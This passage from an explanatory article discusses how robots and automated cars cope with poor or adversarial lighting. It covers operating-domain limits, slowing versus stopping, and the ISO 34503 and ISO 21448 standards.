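Wang and colleagues also describe a defence in which the robot moves to get another view of a suspicious object. They conclude that research on physical defences for navigation remains limited, and suggest monitoring each system while it runs. Models that keep learning during use may add a new weakness, because someone who controls the light also controls part of the training data.

### Limits on where and when a machine operates

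A robot can avoid some failures by not working in the conditions that cause them. Suppose a household robot fails on 40% of trips below 10 lux and 4% of trips in better light, and that 50 trips in 1,000 are that dark. Without a limit, it fails 58 times. If it refuses to start below 10 lux, it fails 38 times and refuses 50 trips, 30 of which would have succeeded. The limit makes sense if a failure means falling down the stairs, but perhaps not if it means leaving a corner of the room dirty.

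Slowing down is often a better first response than stopping. It shortens the stopping distance and improves the camera's images. At a quarter of the speed, a camera can use four times the exposure with the same motion blur, which doubles the signal-to-noise ratio where shot noise dominates. Slowing down helps less in dense fog, because a longer exposure also collects more light scattered by the fog.

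Stopping is safe for a robot vacuum cleaner in an empty room, but a car that stops in a motorway lane in fog may cause a collision. The car needs to start pulling over while it can still detect the hard shoulder. A drone needs enough usable images, or another sensor, to land. The operating limits for such machines therefore have to leave enough margin to complete these manoeuvres.

For cars, two international standards require developers to consider these conditions in advance. One of them, ISO 34503 (2023), sets out how to describe an automated driving system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to work. The description covers the road, the surrounding traffic, and environmental conditions such as rain, airborne particles and illumination. "Daytime" alone would be a poor limit, since it includes both an overcast noon and a low sun straight ahead.

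ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. It requires developers to identify triggering conditions, such as glare that hides a pedestrian, and to judge whether the resulting risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they can improve the system or restrict its use. They also have to look for dangerous conditions they don't yet know about, and searches like those for harmful lighting can help. The standard sets no light level at which every car must stop, because the safe limit depends on the car's sensors and software.

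A written limit doesn't protect people if the car can't recognise that it has crossed it, and NHTSA alleges this failure in its Tesla investigation. ISO 21448 also leaves cybersecurity threats to other standards, so it clearly covers low sun but may not cover a lamp that someone aims at a camera to cause a crash. If a developer strictly separates safety and security work, both teams could therefore end up testing the same glare, or neither team could test it.
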